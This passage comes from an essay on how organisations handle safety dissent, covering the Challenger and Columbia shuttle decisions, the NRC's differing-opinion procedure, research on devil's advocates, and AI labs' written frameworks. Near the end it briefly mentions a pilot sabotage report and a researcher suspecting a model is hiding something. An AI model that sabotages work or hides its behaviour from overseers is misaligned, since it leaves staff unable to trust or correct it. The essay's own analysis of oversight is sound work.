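NASA lost two shuttles in those 135 flights. If management had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% on the engineers' figure. (This treats all flights as equally risky, although NASA changed the shuttle after each accident.)

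NASA managers did not have the evidence to support their estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle on each flight. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which was only enough to rule out a risk above about 12% per flight with 95% confidence. Feynman pointed out that confirming a risk of 1 in 100,000 would take an inordinate number of flights.

Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. For the shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, while NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000. An organisation can learn a lot by asking people separately for such estimates and having them explain the differences. Anthropic lost that opportunity when it made "under 50%" the lowest answer its staff could choose.

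Feynman also found that NASA's standards had slipped. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Officials took earlier flights with damaged O-rings as evidence that the damage was tolerable, though the designers had not expected any. xAI similarly dropped its draft capability thresholds after releasing a model that exceeded them.

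### Columbia and the changes at NASA

Columbia disintegrated on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers cancelled the request. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see these strikes as a maintenance problem.

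In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had again made engineers prove that the situation was unsafe. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email that called the refusal to seek pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it. Since Challenger, NASA had urged its staff to speak up, so encouragement was evidently not enough.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself. NASA created the authority and later turned it into separate lines of engineering, safety and medical authority that run alongside project management.

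NASA also set up a formal dissent process. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and lodge a dissent. If someone dissents, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take it to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing, up to NASA's Administrator. Writing the document together is useful because it shows whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

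In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another source of loose foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, explaining that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials accepted that the crew would have a refuge and did not appeal. The public knew about the disagreement before the launch. Griffin knew the officials' objections when he made his decision. Discovery came back safely, though that does not show he was right.

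### How the nuclear regulator handles a dissent

The US nuclear regulator created its differing professional opinion procedure around 1976, apparently because some staff had taken technical concerns to the public, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out how it now works:

1. Filing. An employee or contractor submits a form that identifies the agency's position, explains the disagreement and assesses what could happen if the agency does not change course. They normally have to discuss the matter informally first. They can suggest panel members, and someone who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager to file for them.
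2. Screening. A programme manager decides within 10 business days whether the case qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
3. Panel. The agency has 10 business days to appoint a panel, normally of three people, one of them from the employee's list. Members should have no authority over the employee and, as far as possible, no part in the disputed position. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee and has to disregard the employee's possible motives. It then has 75 business days to report.
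4. Written decision. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document, gives the employee a decision and reasons within 30 business days. The panel's advice is not binding.
5. Appeal. An employee has 15 business days to appeal, either to the agency's top staff official or to the commissioners, depending on the office. Contractors cannot appeal. The agency aims to answer within 77 business days.
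6. Publication. Once the agency has closed the case, it considers releasing the file if the employee has asked for this, with redactions where necessary.

These periods are all goals, and managers can extend them. A case that goes to appeal could take 227 business days (135 + 15 + 77), or about 45 weeks, and still meet every goal.

The procedure's main weakness is that the head of the office under challenge usually makes the decision. The panel is more independent, but that person can reject its report. The written reasons and the appeal make a careless rejection harder. Staff also keep their right to go to the agency's inspector general or to Congress.

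The procedure covers only positions the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has already adopted. The agency says a separate non-concurrence process covers draft positions still under staff review. A regulator needs both because the best time to object is before a decision, but people sometimes learn only later that the decision was wrong.

Two cases show how much a formal objection depends on the panel that reviews it. The regulator had let a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run for up to 62 days with an emergency generator out of service, and an employee named Pruett objected. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the regulator, describes the review in *NRC’s Decision Making*. Managers chose three of the four panel members, and the fourth was one of Pruett's candidates. A majority sided with management, but the panel also made 18 useful observations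 about how the agency had reached its decision.

The other case concerned the Cooper plant in Nebraska. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* recounts that an employee argued the regulator had cited the plant for five violations when no requirement applied, and the panel agreed. This dissenter thought the agency had been too strict, and a procedure that allows such objections is more credible than one that can only lead to more caution.

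### Whether staff trust the procedure

A survey by the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that many of the regulator's staff feared negative consequences if they used either this procedure or the non-concurrence process, and lacked confidence in senior management.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that in 2015, 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone who suffered a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view. Another of the group's summaries of staff surveys, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, reports that only 15% would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing professional opinion procedure.

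The 15% may be low simply because staff prefer to talk to their manager, as the rules tell them to do first. But it limits what the procedure can catch. If three people notice a fault and each independently has a 15% chance of filing, the chance that at least one does is 39%, compared with 88% if each had a 50% chance.

People who had used the procedure gave the worst reports. According to a leaked study described by Utility Dive, every respondent to a 2016 survey of users felt that the agency had excluded them from work and passed them over for promotion. The respondents chose to take part, and people who lose an argument may blame it for later disappointments. Even so, colleagues who hear such stories will probably keep quiet. The agency replied that it strongly believed in letting staff speak up without fear.

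The US nuclear regulator looked for faults in its own dissent procedures. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about them from surveys, interviews and written comments. The concerns covered trust, the independence and quality of reviews, and how long cases took. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the rest.

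Harrison also compared the nuclear regulator with NASA, two other federal agencies and the drug company Pfizer. NASA, Pfizer and the Food and Drug Administration each had an ombudsman, and Harrison recommended one for the regulator. The Food and Drug Administration had improved its staff survey results by making differing opinions more visible. People are presumably more willing to object if they can see that others have objected and got a proper answer. The number of objections is a poor measure of success, since it can fall because staff have fewer worries or because they have given up.

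The regulator revised its rules in 2023, but the problem remained. Former commissioners, senior managers and staff spent part of a Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) workshop on the agency's culture discussing how to improve the dissent procedures.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A company could try to avoid all this by assigning someone to object. The psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested the idea in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Small groups discussed a problem, and one member of each argued for a minority view. In some groups that person really held the view. In others, the researchers had openly asked the person to play devil's advocate, and varied what the group knew about the person's real opinion. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced any version of the devil's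 advocate.

One likely reason is that nobody can persuade a person who is playing a part, so the group has less reason to engage with the arguments. People may also feel that they have dealt with the other side just by listening to it. Nemeth's research found signs that a devil's advocate can lead people to think of more support for what they already believed.

The experiment was limited because its participants were students in short discussions with no jobs or friendships at stake, and because the researchers counted and rated ideas but did not test whether groups made the right decisions. But Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar among employees and managers in 2002. Groups tend to look for information that supports the view they already hold, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than an assigned devil's advocate did, though the advocate helped somewhat. Charles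 Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments also found that a devil's advocate generally improved decisions compared with following an expert's recommendation.

An assigned critic therefore seems better than none but worse than someone who sincerely disagrees. Anthropic's Stress-Testing team is assigned to challenge the company's risk reports, and its members may well disagree sincerely, but the company chose them. A company could easily improve such a review by adding someone who had already objected. For example, OpenAI could have asked the testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update to write the case against launching it.

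### What rigorous debate requires

Six requirements follow from this record:

1. Objectors can see the evidence. Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from earlier flights himself, so he could argue from the soot he had seen.
2. The organisation protects them. Otherwise few people will object, as the nuclear regulator found.
3. They receive a written answer from someone who did not make the disputed judgement. A manager who has to write down why an objection fails may notice that it doesn't.
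4. They can appeal to someone above the people who turned them down.
5. The case leaves a record that outsiders can inspect, if necessary with redactions.
6. Those who want to proceed carry the burden of proof. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was before both shuttle accidents.

None of these gives an objector a veto. Griffin could have met all six and still launched Discovery.

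The evidence for the list is uneven. The experiments tested sincere disagreement, not whole procedures, and nobody has randomly assigned organisations to have or lack an appeal route. Investigators also study disasters, where the dissenters turned out to be right, and seldom hear about objections that would have stopped a harmless launch. The case seems strongest for the burden of proof and a route to the top decision-makers, because NASA failed on both before each accident.

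### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies' published rules cover who decides in much more detail than what happens when someone disagrees. The table draws on their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI has tightened its procedures since July 2026, so some details may have changed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
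| Who decides | Company leaders, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function", previously three named councils |
| Access to evidence | Staff can ask for a summary of test results and of the group's advice | Staff receive summaries of the main reports | No stated right |
| Protection | A separate policy on raising concerns | Anonymous reporting and a promise of no retaliation | Nothing in the framework |
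| Written answer | The company investigates reported breaches but does not promise a reply | Internal teams give feedback and the company investigates reported breaches, but it does not promise a reply | No stated duty |
| Appeal | The board can reverse a decision, but staff have no stated right to bring one to it | Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to board members | No stated route |
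| Public record | System cards, with no requirement to report dissent | Published reports, with no general requirement to report individual dissent | Published reports, with no requirement to report dissent |
| Burden of proof | A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release | The company must show that a model is below a threshold or treat it as above | A model past a threshold needs an adequate safety case before general release |

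All three companies do best on the burden of proof, at least in their written rules. Anthropic's 2025 rule is the clearest because it specifies in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for severe alerts works the same way, since doubt leads to a pause. Google DeepMind's rule depends on who judges the safety case, which its current framework no longer specifies.

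The companies do worst on written answers and appeals. Their reporting channels mostly deal with breaches of the policy, but a researcher who thinks a test is too easy may not be alleging a breach, just as Boisjoly was not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for anonymous reports, which helps a little, but an update on an investigation is not a reasoned reply to a technical argument.

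Anthropic's written protections for staff are the best of the three companies', and it came closest to publishing a dissent when it released the Stress-Testing team's review alongside the pilot sabotage report. OpenAI's promise to let staff see test summaries is also valuable, because people can't object to results they don't know about. But OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute it has not explained, and staff will probably give more weight to the dismissals than to the policy.

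OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also lacks the independence that the Columbia board wanted for NASA's technical authority. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can reject its advice. An advisory group can still be useful if people know when its advice has been rejected. OpenAI could publish how often that has happened.

The company's reports currently reveal little about how the group reaches its view. In the introduction to the system card for its April 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI writes that the group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not say there whether anyone disagreed. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology, partly because its earlier models had already been close to that threshold. Readers could learn a lot from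 one more sentence giving the split of opinion on o3 and the main argument of any dissenters.

### Cost, delay and leaks

A serious dissent procedure takes up the time of people who are hard to replace. If three panel members at the nuclear regulator each spend a third of their 75 business days on a case, the case takes 75 working days in total. Harrison's interviewees broadly agreed that the effort should match the importance of the issue. An AI company could do the same by answering most objections with a one-page reply and convening a panel for those that might change a release.

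Delay is a bigger problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a dispute that took 45 weeks could outlast several models. But that timetable comes from a procedure for challenging settled positions, and the engineers at Thiokol needed an answer by morning. A company could promise to answer in writing, before release, any objection filed by a stated deadline, and leave the full panel review and appeal until afterwards. An objection would not automatically stop the launch, so one stubborn employee could not hold up a product indefinitely. For dangers that a company can't reverse after release, the appeal would have to come before release.

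The companies also worry about leaks, with good reason, because a researcher who objects to a biological test may have to describe exactly what the model got right. For classified and other protected information, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricts who can see an open case and reviews the file before any release. A formal route for dissent might reduce leaks, since the regulator apparently created its own after staff had gone public. A clear procedure would also have made OpenAI's dispute with Korbak and his colleagues easier to settle.

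A company's lawyers may object to written dissent more strongly than its security staff do. A written warning that managers overruled would be valuable evidence for someone suing the company after an accident, and California is already suing OpenAI. Companies therefore have a reason to keep objections oral, so a voluntary procedure may work least well for the most serious warnings. A law requiring written records would remove the advantage of not having them.

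### Where the comparison with spaceflight fails

NASA could argue about a 53°F launch limit because engineers knew roughly what cold does to rubber and could have tested it further. An AI researcher who thinks a model is hiding something may have only a few odd transcripts and no agreed theory of what they mean. A company that demands a firm number before it acts will dismiss many valid warnings, but it could not release anything if it acted on every odd transcript.

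A shuttle was also most dangerous on a date everyone knew in advance, but an AI model can do harm long before its release, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Staff therefore need a way to object to a training run while it is under way.

The people at risk are different too. Astronauts volunteer and know that spaceflight is dangerous, even if NASA did not tell Challenger's crew about the O-rings. Most people whom a failure at an AI company could harm have not agreed to the risk, which is a reason to demand more proof of safety than NASA did.

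Competition can make waiting riskier for an AI company than it was for NASA. If NASA postponed a launch, nobody else was going to fly the shuttle instead, but if an AI company waits, a less careful rival may release a similar model first. This doesn't justify moving the burden of proof back to the objectors, since every company could use the same excuse. But it does make it unreasonable to demand proof of perfect safety. NASA's engineers were willing to fly at a risk of about 1 in 100. AI companies have not said what risk they would accept, so even a manager who sincerely takes on the burden of proof has no agreed standard to meet.
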